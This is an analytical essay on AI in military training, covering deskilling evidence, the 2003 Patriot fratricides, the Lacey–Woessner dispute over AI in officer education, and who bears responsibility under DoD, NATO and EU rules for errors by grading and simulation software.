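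The best-known test with a language model involved civilian teenagers. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes totalling nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school to three kinds of mathematics practice. One group had only notes and textbooks, another had a GPT-4 chat program that answered whatever they asked, and the third had a guarded version that used teachers' notes on common mistakes and gave hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without help.

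| Group | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chat program | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The guarded tutor avoided the harm, but its students learned no more than those with textbooks, even though their practice scores more than doubled. A school that looked only at practice scores would have considered both programs a great success.

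The unrestricted program also got about half of the problems wrong, so some students may have learned its mistakes. A later civilian study makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) describes three randomised experiments that Grace Liu and colleagues ran with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* reports that the researchers had loaded the correct solutions into the assistant. People who had used it still solved fewer of the final problems than the unaided group and skipped almost twice as many.

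In a second experiment with 667 people, those who had used the assistant also did worse once it was removed, although the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant overall. About 61 per cent of those with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers, and their scores fell sharply once it was gone. They had done as well as the others on a pre-test, but they chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused the fall.

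The experiments probably measured a loss of effort more than a loss of skill, since people don't forget fractions in ten minutes, and removing the automated help without warning may have annoyed them. Lost effort would still matter to a staff whose planning software stops working halfway through an exercise.

### Experienced doctors after routine AI use

The main evidence that automation may weaken the skills of people who are already trained comes from civilian medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without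 it in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop in the doctors' performance is consistent with deskilling but doesn't prove it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and they had no comparison group of similar centres that continued without it. The later patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed, and workloads also changed. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have just paid less attention without the highlighting. A reminder or a few weeks of unaided work might then restore their performance, but the study did not test whether they recovered.

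### What these studies can tell armed forces

The Turkish experiment is most relevant to recruits and cadets learning a procedure that has a right answer, such as computing firing data, and much less relevant to a colonel judging a campaign plan. The Polish study is closest to the work of people who search images for rare objects, such as analysts watching drone video. Both studies give an armed force good reason to test people without the software, but they can't show how much skill its own soldiers would lose, because those soldiers differ from the studies' participants in age, motivation, task and hours of use.

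Most recent military studies have not compared what people can do unaided after training with and without AI. The West Point experiment tested whether cadets accepted wrong advice, and the staff college's wargame counted turns and risks. Older plans have the same gap. In *Building a Human-Machine Teaming Training Testbed*, Walsh, Halverson and colleagues (2018) propose a simulator for drone crews and predict that crews will perform better when a software agent is present. They may well be right, but their experiment could not show how the crews would perform once the agent was removed.

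Some skills may not be worth keeping. Kahn traces bombing from the mechanical bombsights of the Second World War to satellite-guided bombs, which only require someone to enter coordinates. Few air forces would want their crews to spend months relearning the old method. The case for practising without a tool is strongest for skills that people need when the tool fails and skills that let them notice the failure. In 2003, some American missile crews lacked the skills to notice that their system had failed.

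### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a U.S. Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. The crew can approve each engagement or, in automatic mode, watch while the system fires by itself.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired. Their missile killed both airmen, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

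Soon afterwards, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at it and hit a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) explains that the system was showing an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. A command post ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently without realising that the battery was in automatic mode and would fire once they were ready.

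Several technical failures contributed. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its Tornado inquiry, Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad and did not reflect the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's equipment for answering the challenge had probably failed. On 2 April, the track was false. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, reports that tests before the war had exposed misclassification problems.

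Command failures left the first crew more isolated than they should have been. The battery went to war before its communications equipment arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of which aircraft were flying where. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence based on the classification and the unanswered challenge. The order about the launchers on 2 April was also a failure of command, whatever the crew had learned in training.

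The first crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry described them as fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had concentrated on generic threats rather than those in Iraq, and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked for an investigation of how crews worked with the system, and Hawley led it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) and earlier reports, he argues that automation changed the crews' job from controlling the system to supervising it, and that the Army wrongly treated supervision as easier. Crews rehearsed drills with expected responses and got little practice judging whether the computer's picture made sense. The Army also often gave the job to fairly junior people. Hawley does not blame the crews for carelessness,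 because they did much as they were trained to do. In 2017, he thought the Army had still not properly dealt with the training problem.

Better training might have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. A crew trained for Iraq might also have asked what could have launched such a missile, since the Iraqi air force was not flying. A crew could learn to check these specific reasons for doubt within a minute, though a working communications link might have made the checks unnecessary.

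But training crews to distrust the system would also have been dangerous. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. A crew that hesitated over every track might have spared the Tornado but let a missile hit a headquarters. Crews needed to know which of the system's classifications were reliable and how to recognise a mistaken one.

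### Practice with faulty automation

People check a machine's advice more carefully if they have experienced its mistakes than if they have only been told it makes them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 civilians run a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed its faults. All of them learned that the software could be wrong, but only some encountered wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis. They still did not check everything they should have, and Bahner and colleagues concluded that the training reduced complacency without eliminating it.

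The kind of failure trainees experience also matters. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of Automation Failures in Training*, trained 45 civilians for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. The software always worked for one group, misdiagnosed faults for another, and missed faults for the third. A week later, all three groups encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with software that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

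On this evidence, a Patriot crew that had practised only with missiles the computer failed to detect would be poorly prepared for an aircraft it mistook for a missile. An annual lesson on the dangers of AI would probably prepare the crew even less. Trainers need to collect the tool's actual failures and have crews practise each important kind repeatedly. They should also include plenty of cases in which the tool is right and mark trainees down for rejecting good advice, or crews may learn that objecting is always the safe answer in class.

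Trainees, as already suggested for reviewers, could make their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer. This gives them practice, though there is little direct evidence that it produces better officers. A lieutenant could choose a crossing site and write down the reasons, then ask the software for its choice and explain any change of mind. The instructor would then see what the lieutenant could do without the software, which can't be seen from the final plan.

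The evidence for withdrawing help gradually is older and comes from simpler skills. In a 1990 civilian experiment by Winstein and Schmidt, people practised an arm movement. One group got feedback on their accuracy after every attempt. The other got it often at first and then less, for about half of the attempts overall. The second group did better on a later test without feedback.

Software for training drone analysts might outline every suspicious vehicle in the first week, do so only on request in the second, and stay off in the third. Tests without the outlines should determine when a trainee moves on, since a high score with the outlines could just mean that the trainee is good at following them. The Navy's Digital Tutor, which rarely gave sailors the answer, is an encouraging example of software that limits how much it helps.

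Later exercises can remove the tool or make it give wrong answers, and these test different abilities. When evaluators cut an artillery platoon's digital fire control, as the U.S. Army's training manual describes, the soldiers know it is gone and have to compute by hand. If the fire control instead gives a plausible but wrong solution, they have to notice the error, and even soldiers who can do the calculation may not think to check it. Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, calls for forces to build "cognitive resilience" into training, and a sensible programme would include both kinds of failure. Instructors must reveal the planted errors afterwards, or the exercise becomes negative training.

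### Should officers work without AI first?

Officers return to school several times during their careers for what the armed forces call professional military education. Two American professors disagree about how much of this education should take place without AI. James Lacey teaches at the Marine Corps War College. Matthew Woessner, formerly of the Army War College, is a dean at the National Defense University.

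Lacey (2025), in *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom*, describes letting students use AI without restriction. One group wrote a 6,000-word essay on a 1777 campaign almost entirely with AI. Lacey concluded that he could no longer assess writing, and planned to teach groups of seven or eight instead of fifteen or sixteen so that he could tell from discussion who had mastered the material. Students would prepare with whole books, AI-written study guides and a chat program for each topic.

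Woessner (2025), in *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, also wants students to use AI, but with regular checkpoints at which they read, reason and answer questions without it. He compares this to his statistics teaching, in which students calculated a regression by hand before using software. He argues that he and Lacey can use AI well because they have decades of knowledge to check it against. At the Army War College, he noticed that students who readily challenged their classmates deferred to a chatbot, even when its framing of a question steered them towards a conclusion.

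Lacey replied in *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that rules suited to teenagers make no sense for war college students, who are around 40 and already know how to read, write and question a machine's output. He would have AI teach the basics for two hours a day and test students before they moved on. Teachers would become coaches, and students would spend the rest of the day on planning exercises, wargames and research.

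His point about age is a fair objection to relying on the Turkish experiment, but it doesn't fully answer Woessner's concern. An officer with eighteen years of tactical experience may still be a beginner at national strategy, which is what a war college teaches. *AI in Military Education*, a 2026 essay by Augier and Porchia for the Center for International Maritime Security, borrows a distinction from medicine. Deskilling, in the essay's narrow sense, means losing a skill one already had, never-skilling means failing to develop it, and mis-skilling means learning it wrongly. Lacey's students are fairly well protected against never-skilling in tactics but not in strategy, and the evidence from the Polish doctors suggests that experience may not protect them against deskilling. The essay applies the distinction to warfighters by analogy and gives no measurements of officers.

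An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional site, argues that losing "productive struggle" is a greater danger than technical failure. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, likewise argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and that AI erodes it. Both arguments are plausible extensions of Bainbridge, but neither piece tests its claims.

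Lacey's evidence is also weak. He quotes students who feel that AI has sharpened their thinking, but people are poor judges of this. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* reports an experiment in which about 500 people solved logical reasoning problems, half of them with ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew the most about AI overestimated the most. One of Lacey's students also warned against using AI as "the easy button", which is close to Woessner's concern.

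Lacey's working model is the Alpha School in Texas, where software teaches for two hours a day and test scores are very high. It is a grade school with pupils from wealthy homes, which makes it an odd model for Lacey, who tells Woessner that military education is not grade school. He also cites a Harvard experiment in which, by his account, physics students with an AI tutor learned in half the time and retained twice as much. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) did find more than double the learning gain. But students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 minutes in class, and they took the test straight afterwards, so the study did not measure retention. The researchers had also designed the tutor to guide students through problems without simply handing over the solutions, so the study is good evidence for a carefully restricted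 tutor but not for unrestricted use.

Woessner relies mostly on his own observations, and one of his examples may count against him. He describes arguing with ChatGPT until it gave up its claim that a state must obey the Geneva Conventions even if its enemy does not. He treats the claim as a faulty conclusion that students might have accepted, though he acknowledges that some scholars hold it. The Red Cross's study of customary humanitarian law also states that the duty to respect that law does not depend on reciprocity. A student who learned from this exchange to keep pushing until ChatGPT agreed would not have learned when doubt is justified.

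Devine and Graham (2026), in *Change or Just Cheating?*, criticise both men. Devine teaches Army officers, and Graham recently graduated from an Army course. They report that officers increasingly break the rules by having AI write their essays and even theses, and that some have admitted spending longer evading detection software than composing their own thoughts. They acknowledge that hard evidence is limited. They accept Lacey's goal of officers who work well with AI, but want deliberate practice both with and without it, partly because an enemy may jam the networks that AI depends on.

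Lacey and Woessner disagree less in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want officers to use AI, and both trust live questioning more than essays. They differ on whether officers need protected periods of unaided work before that questioning. Neither seems to have changed his mind. In *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, Woessner (2026) still insists that AI must not displace students' progress in reading, writing and critical thinking, while Small Wars Journal's *JSOU’s SOF Professional Podcast* (2026) introduces Lacey as arguing that resisting AI in the classroom is no longer viable.

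### Evidence that would decide the dispute

Woessner prefers the oral examination as a check. The Army War College's version is closed-book and lasts 90 minutes. A student answers three questions from a list of 12 known in advance, then follow-up questions that the examiners improvise. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that eight faculty members gave a version of this exam to four commercial AI models, and all four passed.

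The examination still has some use for people, since a student in the room cannot consult a chatbot, but a fluent, well-organised answer is weaker evidence of judgement than examiners may have assumed. Boyce and colleagues say that the models showed strategic knowledge but not the judgement and reasoning that military intellect requires. The trial was small, and the examiners knew they were questioning machines. Students can also prepare with AI. One of Lacey's students used it to predict all four of his examination questions. An oral examination can show whether he could defend an answer after preparing this way, but not whether he would have learned more without AI.

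A better test would randomly assign seminars to Lacey's approach or Woessner's, with the same instructors, class sizes and hours. Equal class sizes matter because Lacey's small groups might help students whatever software they used. Several months after the course, every officer would work on unfamiliar staff problems without AI, with sound AI advice, and with AI advice containing a serious mistake. Graders who did not know which course an officer had taken would assess the decisions and the reasons for them.

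The experiment would need about 175 officers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, if their results were independent. But officers in the same seminar share an instructor and learn from one another, so their results are probably correlated. With 15 officers to a seminar and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their scores, each group would need 1.7 times as many people, or about 300 officers in 20 seminars. A small college would need partners or several years to reach that number.

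Waiting for results from the field would take longer and give a less certain answer. War on the Rocks' *Faster Wars, Smarter Minds* (2025) notes that the effects of military education become clear only when leaders apply it years later. *The Next School of War* (Tracy and Jensen, 2026), which describes reforms at Lacey's university, says the real measure will be whether commanding officers find graduates better prepared. It is worth asking them, but a commander who sees only an officer's finished work may be rating the software that helped produce it.

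If Lacey's officers did as well as Woessner's without AI and caught as many of its mistakes, there would be little reason to protect unaided work. If they did worse without AI, caught fewer mistakes and did no better with sound advice, Woessner would be right. A mixed result is more likely. In an invented example, Lacey's officers average 85 with AI and 60 without it, while Woessner's average 80 and 70. If every task counted equally, Lacey's officers would do better overall as long as AI was unavailable for less than a third of tasks. An armed force that expected to lose its networks only during the first days of a war might still prefer Woessner's officers, because the tasks in those days could matter more.

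## Who is responsible and which rules apply

Some grades will be wrong and some exercises will teach the wrong lesson, whether or not officers learn with AI. *Artificial Intelligence Comes to the Ranks*, a Military.com article, raises the question of whether the instructor, the developer or the institution is responsible when a model errs in an exercise. It gives no answer and leaves out the commander who decided to use the model. Responsibility depends largely on what each party knew or should have found out, and on what they could have changed.

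### A major who should have passed

Suppose a staff college replaces a manual in June. In September a major bases an exam answer on the new manual, but the grading software still uses the old one. It marks her answer down as a doctrinal mistake and recommends 68, when the pass mark is 70. The instructor accepts the recommendation, and the failure goes on her record.

The instructor teaches the new manual and had the authority to change the grade. If he had half an hour to read the paper but accepted the 68 without doing so, he deserves much of the blame. If the college gave him six minutes, he could do little more than check that the software's comments sounded reasonable, which they did because they cited a real manual.

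The developers knew that someone had to replace the stored manuals by hand, and they could have shown the manual's date beside each grade. If they warned the college in writing, whoever received the warning bears more of the responsibility. The college's commandant may have known nothing about the stored manuals, but he set the instructors' workload and allowed the software to grade exams that count. He could easily have asked how long instructors spent on each exam.

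The Army knew that it was replacing the manual. It also decides whether an officer who fails can get a new grade from someone who has not seen the software's grade. American officers can ask a military records correction board to correct an error or remove an injustice, but the major might miss a promotion before the board rules.

The instructor still owes her an explanation and a corrected grade, even if the mistake was mainly someone else's fault.

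### A company that learned to stop under trees

In another invented case, a tank company trains for three weeks against simulated drones. The drones lose sight of any vehicle that stops under trees, so the crews learn to stop under the nearest trees whenever one appears. Their simulated losses fall by half. Real drones may carry thermal cameras that can detect a hot engine through thin foliage. In combat, the company loses four tanks that should have kept moving.

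Nobody approved this habit. The instructors watched every session and could have frozen any of them, but each halt looked like sensible use of cover, and the results were improving. Release authority gives little protection here, because the harm came from a pattern over three weeks and no single output looked wrong.

The developers knew that their simulated drones had no thermal cameras. Every simulation leaves things out, so the omission was a fault only if they failed to tell the users or sold the program for a purpose it could not serve. The commander knew which enemy the company would face, and could have spent an afternoon testing the crews against a real drone with a thermal camera.

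In the U.S. Defense Department's formal accreditation process, an official certifies that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. If officials had accredited this simulation for practising route planning, the accreditation would not have covered tactics against drones. The institution would then have failed by not checking the simulation again when its purpose changed.

A developer's silence could also matter in court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court gave military contractors a defence against claims over design defects. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. A developer who kept quiet about the missing cameras would have trouble meeting the last condition, if a court applied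 this defence to a simulator at all.

### The moral crumple zone

An investigation into the lost tanks might well examine only the crews who stopped. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this kind of outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

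One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators took the light to mean the valve was shut, and they later received much of the blame.

Release authority can put an instructor in the same position. Suppose software grades 1,000 exams and gets 5 per cent wrong, and instructors catch 40 per cent of the errors and add none of their own. Then 30 wrong grades go out, each with an instructor's signature. A commandant who knew the error and catch rates could have predicted about that many before the course began, even though each one looks like a personal lapse.

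A fair test of an instructor's responsibility for missing a mistake is whether another competent instructor, with the same time and information, would probably have caught it. Schools can answer this if they have planted errors and counted how many their reviewers find. If reviewers catch 40 per cent, missing an error is normal and the fault lies mainly with the people who designed the review, but if they catch 95 per cent, the instructor has much more to explain.

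Release authority does not always create a crumple zone. An instructor who has the time, information, competence and authority that meaningful human control requires, but signs without reading, can fairly be blamed. The signature also gives the major someone to approach about her grade, which she might not have if it came from "the system". To keep these benefits without the unfair blame, a college could let instructors refuse to sign when they lack time and have the commandant sign to accept responsibility for their workload.

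An American officer at African Lion 2026, an exercise in Morocco, told CBS News (2026) that "we can never delegate the responsibility of the decisions over to a computer". He is right that software cannot be held responsible for a decision, but that does not mean the person who approved it bears all the responsibility. In one drill at the same exercise, a targeting decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes. Whoever sets that pace shares responsibility for what the approving officer has no time to check.

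### What the weapons directive covers

The most often cited American rule on human control is DoD Directive 3000.09. The version discussed here is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so some details may have changed.

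Under the 2023 directive, commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force, but a person does not have to be in the loop. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The services may develop and field such weapons if senior officials approve both stages. Some types do not need this approval, such as certain supervised systems that defend bases against missiles.

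The directive requires the services to certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics well enough to exercise judgement and use it with care. The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to defeat it. Patriot crews would have been much better prepared for false alarms in 2003 if the Army had met such a standard.

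The periodic review may soon need to cover more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages a move from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if operators do move to a monitoring role, "on the loop", courses that only teach them to approve individual targets will not prepare them for it.

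The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover Athena, the staff college's grading tool, or software that writes injects or plays a simulated enemy. It can still affect training indirectly. If crews learn from a simulator that an autonomous gun never mistakes a truck for a tank, the service is failing in its duty to explain the gun's limits and would have to correct the training. However, the directive would not require an instructor to approve the simulator's output.

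### Principles for other military AI

The Defense Department's five AI principles, adopted in February 2020, are broad enough to cover training software. Under them, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. "Traceable" means that the relevant people understand the technology and can audit its methods and data. If the grading tool had been traceable, the major's instructor could have seen which manual the tool was using.

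The principles are still part of the 2023 directive, so weapons developers have to plan for them before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon. Grading tools don't go through that approval. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets, developed from the earlier principles, for putting responsible AI into practice. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of them for the GAO, Congress's auditor, stressed that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction.

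KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review that the GAO published on 14 October 2026. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

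The figures may not be typical of training software, because ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the ones KJZZ describes are mostly for operations. The staffing problem is probably more relevant to schools. The division that helps teach the department about responsible AI had authority to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, so a school that wants advice on a grading tool may wait a long time for it.

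The Pentagon is pushing for faster adoption of AI, and in January 2026 it announced a strategy of becoming "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". This goal gives a training command a reason to buy more software but doesn't specify who should approve the software's output.

Trump's June memorandum also requires the national-security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. A college could arguably meet this requirement by letting instructors reverse grades afterwards, so the memorandum does not require a human in the loop in training either.

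Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Michael Horowitz assess the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who also worked on the aircraft-identification experiment, welcomes its emphasis on commanders' responsibility for the appropriate use of AI. He says this works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances.

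The specific duty on commanders is narrower than his summary suggests, since it concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. An outdated manual in a grading tool does not obviously fall under any of these. The memorandum also creates no right enforceable in court, so the major could not sue under it.

The rules for developers are more specific. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction in effect since 8 September 2026. Development teams remain fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, which could help an investigator trace a fault in a simulator. The instruction covers how teams build software, so it does not address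 an instructor's use of the finished product to grade an exam.

### The Senate's proposals

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 has lacked a clear definition. The committee's text would make it more concrete by requiring that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control in an emergency. The system would also have to give its controllers adequate data and record how it selected targets.

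The committee also wants a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository covered simulators, another unit could learn about the drones without thermal cameras before it lost any tanks. But the committee emphasises target selection and the use of force, which suggests that it was thinking about operations, so a school could not assume that the repository would cover its software.

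The committee's approval did not make these provisions law. In early October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted that another part of the same draft, on a new command for autonomous systems, existed only in the Senate's version and might not survive into the final bill. The human-judgement provisions faced the same legislative process, so their future was also uncertain. Even if they pass, the Pentagon office that would test the systems may struggle, because the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

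### NATO and the European Union

NATO's 2021 AI strategy has six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the American list and call for clear human responsibility. They apply to the AI that NATO and its members develop or consider deploying, which is broad enough to include the exercise tools on Maven Smart System. The principles are political commitments and leave practical details, such as how many injects a controller may approve in an hour, to the alliance and its members.

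The EU's AI Act is much more specific about education. Its high-risk list includes many systems that evaluate learning outcomes, decide admissions or monitor students for cheating during tests. Systems that only do a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished can be exempt, unless they profile people. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

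The Act's list comes fairly close to the conditions for meaningful human control. It omits time, although "support" could include it, and the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A school could therefore appoint well-trained overseers and still give each of them too many papers.

These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

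The Act does not apply to systems that organisations use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The same software could therefore be high-risk when it grades Estonian rescue commanders but outside the law when it grades army officers. A company that sells a grading tool to both universities and armed forces must make the tool comply for the civilian market. A staff college that buys it would benefit from the safer design, but the college's own military use would be exempt, so it would not have to appoint a competent overseer.

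The EU AI Act's military exemption makes sense for many weapons and secret systems. It is harder to justify for a written exam, where a faulty grade harms an officer much as it would a civil servant. But the EU has limited authority over national defence, so extending the Act to staff colleges would raise legal questions largely separate from whether the oversight it requires is useful.

### Letting software earn its independence

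Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks computer networks, decides differently how much oversight an AI agent needs. Riley Ceder reports in Military Times that personnel watch agents carry out routine tasks before a governance board decides whether each agent may do its task unsupervised. The command gives each agent the same work role as a human and trains it for that role. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says a human is currently in the loop for all the work.

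Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already govern them. The command's board is therefore a useful example of an organisation working out for itself which tasks need a person.

Tying independence to performance is sensible, because a tool that has worked well deserves more trust than an untested one. But Ceder does not mention any error rate or number of trials that the board requires, and both matter. If observers see no errors in 300 similar tasks, the agent's true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 per cent, or about 2 per cent if they notice only half of its errors. Showing an error rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 tasks without an error,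 even if observers noticed every error.

The board would also need to count mistakes that people corrected before they had any effect. Otherwise, it could grant an agent independence based on a record that depended on supervision. A change to the underlying model would be a good reason to restart testing.

Eubank said that an agent completed in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. The teams of agents check in with human teams daily, so at that speed one check-in might have to cover work that would take a person three months. If the agent's work takes effect between check-ins, the person is on the loop rather than in it, despite the command's description.

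A training school could use this approach for low-stakes tasks. For example, software might mark practice quizzes under supervision for a term, then without supervision if its errors stay within a limit the school set beforehand. Large staff exercises like Virtual Warrior offer too few similar cases for this.

### The case for and against a specific rule

Existing rules cover some parts of training. Only a U.S. Army commander may rate a unit as trained, whatever software reports, and officials can refuse to accredit a simulator. But the American, NATO and EU rules described above do not specify who must release a machine-written inject, how much time an instructor must have to review a machine-graded paper, or whether trainees must know that software recommended their grade. The services, schools and exercise staff largely decide these matters themselves. For example, Operation Sluss-Tiller's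 planners treat all AI output as a draft, while a staff college elective let software give final grades with spot checks.

Local policy has advantages. A rifle range and a war college need different controls, and the people who run them know which mistakes matter. Most errors in training are also easier to correct than errors in combat, which makes schools a good place to experiment. A central rule that required a signature for every output would probably produce thousands of meaningless approvals and more moral crumple zones. The Pentagon might not be able to enforce such a rule anyway, because the office that teaches responsible AI has three people.

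The argument for a rule is strongest where local policy cannot protect the people affected. Trainees have to accept whatever system their school uses, and a wrong grade can still affect them at their next post. A school that finds a flaw in a simulator may have no duty to tell other schools that use it. Commandants under pressure to cut staff have a reason not to find out how many errors their instructors miss.

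A narrow rule could deal with these problems without requiring approval of everything. If an officer failed on a machine's recommendation, an instructor who had not seen that recommendation would regrade the work. If 2 per cent of the 19,200 essays at the staff college failed, regrading them at half an hour each would take 192 hours a year, which is a small amount of time to spend protecting careers. Schools would also have to publish their reviewers' catch rates for graded exams and report serious simulator flaws to every unit that uses the same software. Practice quizzes, weather reports and most other routine material could stay under local policy.
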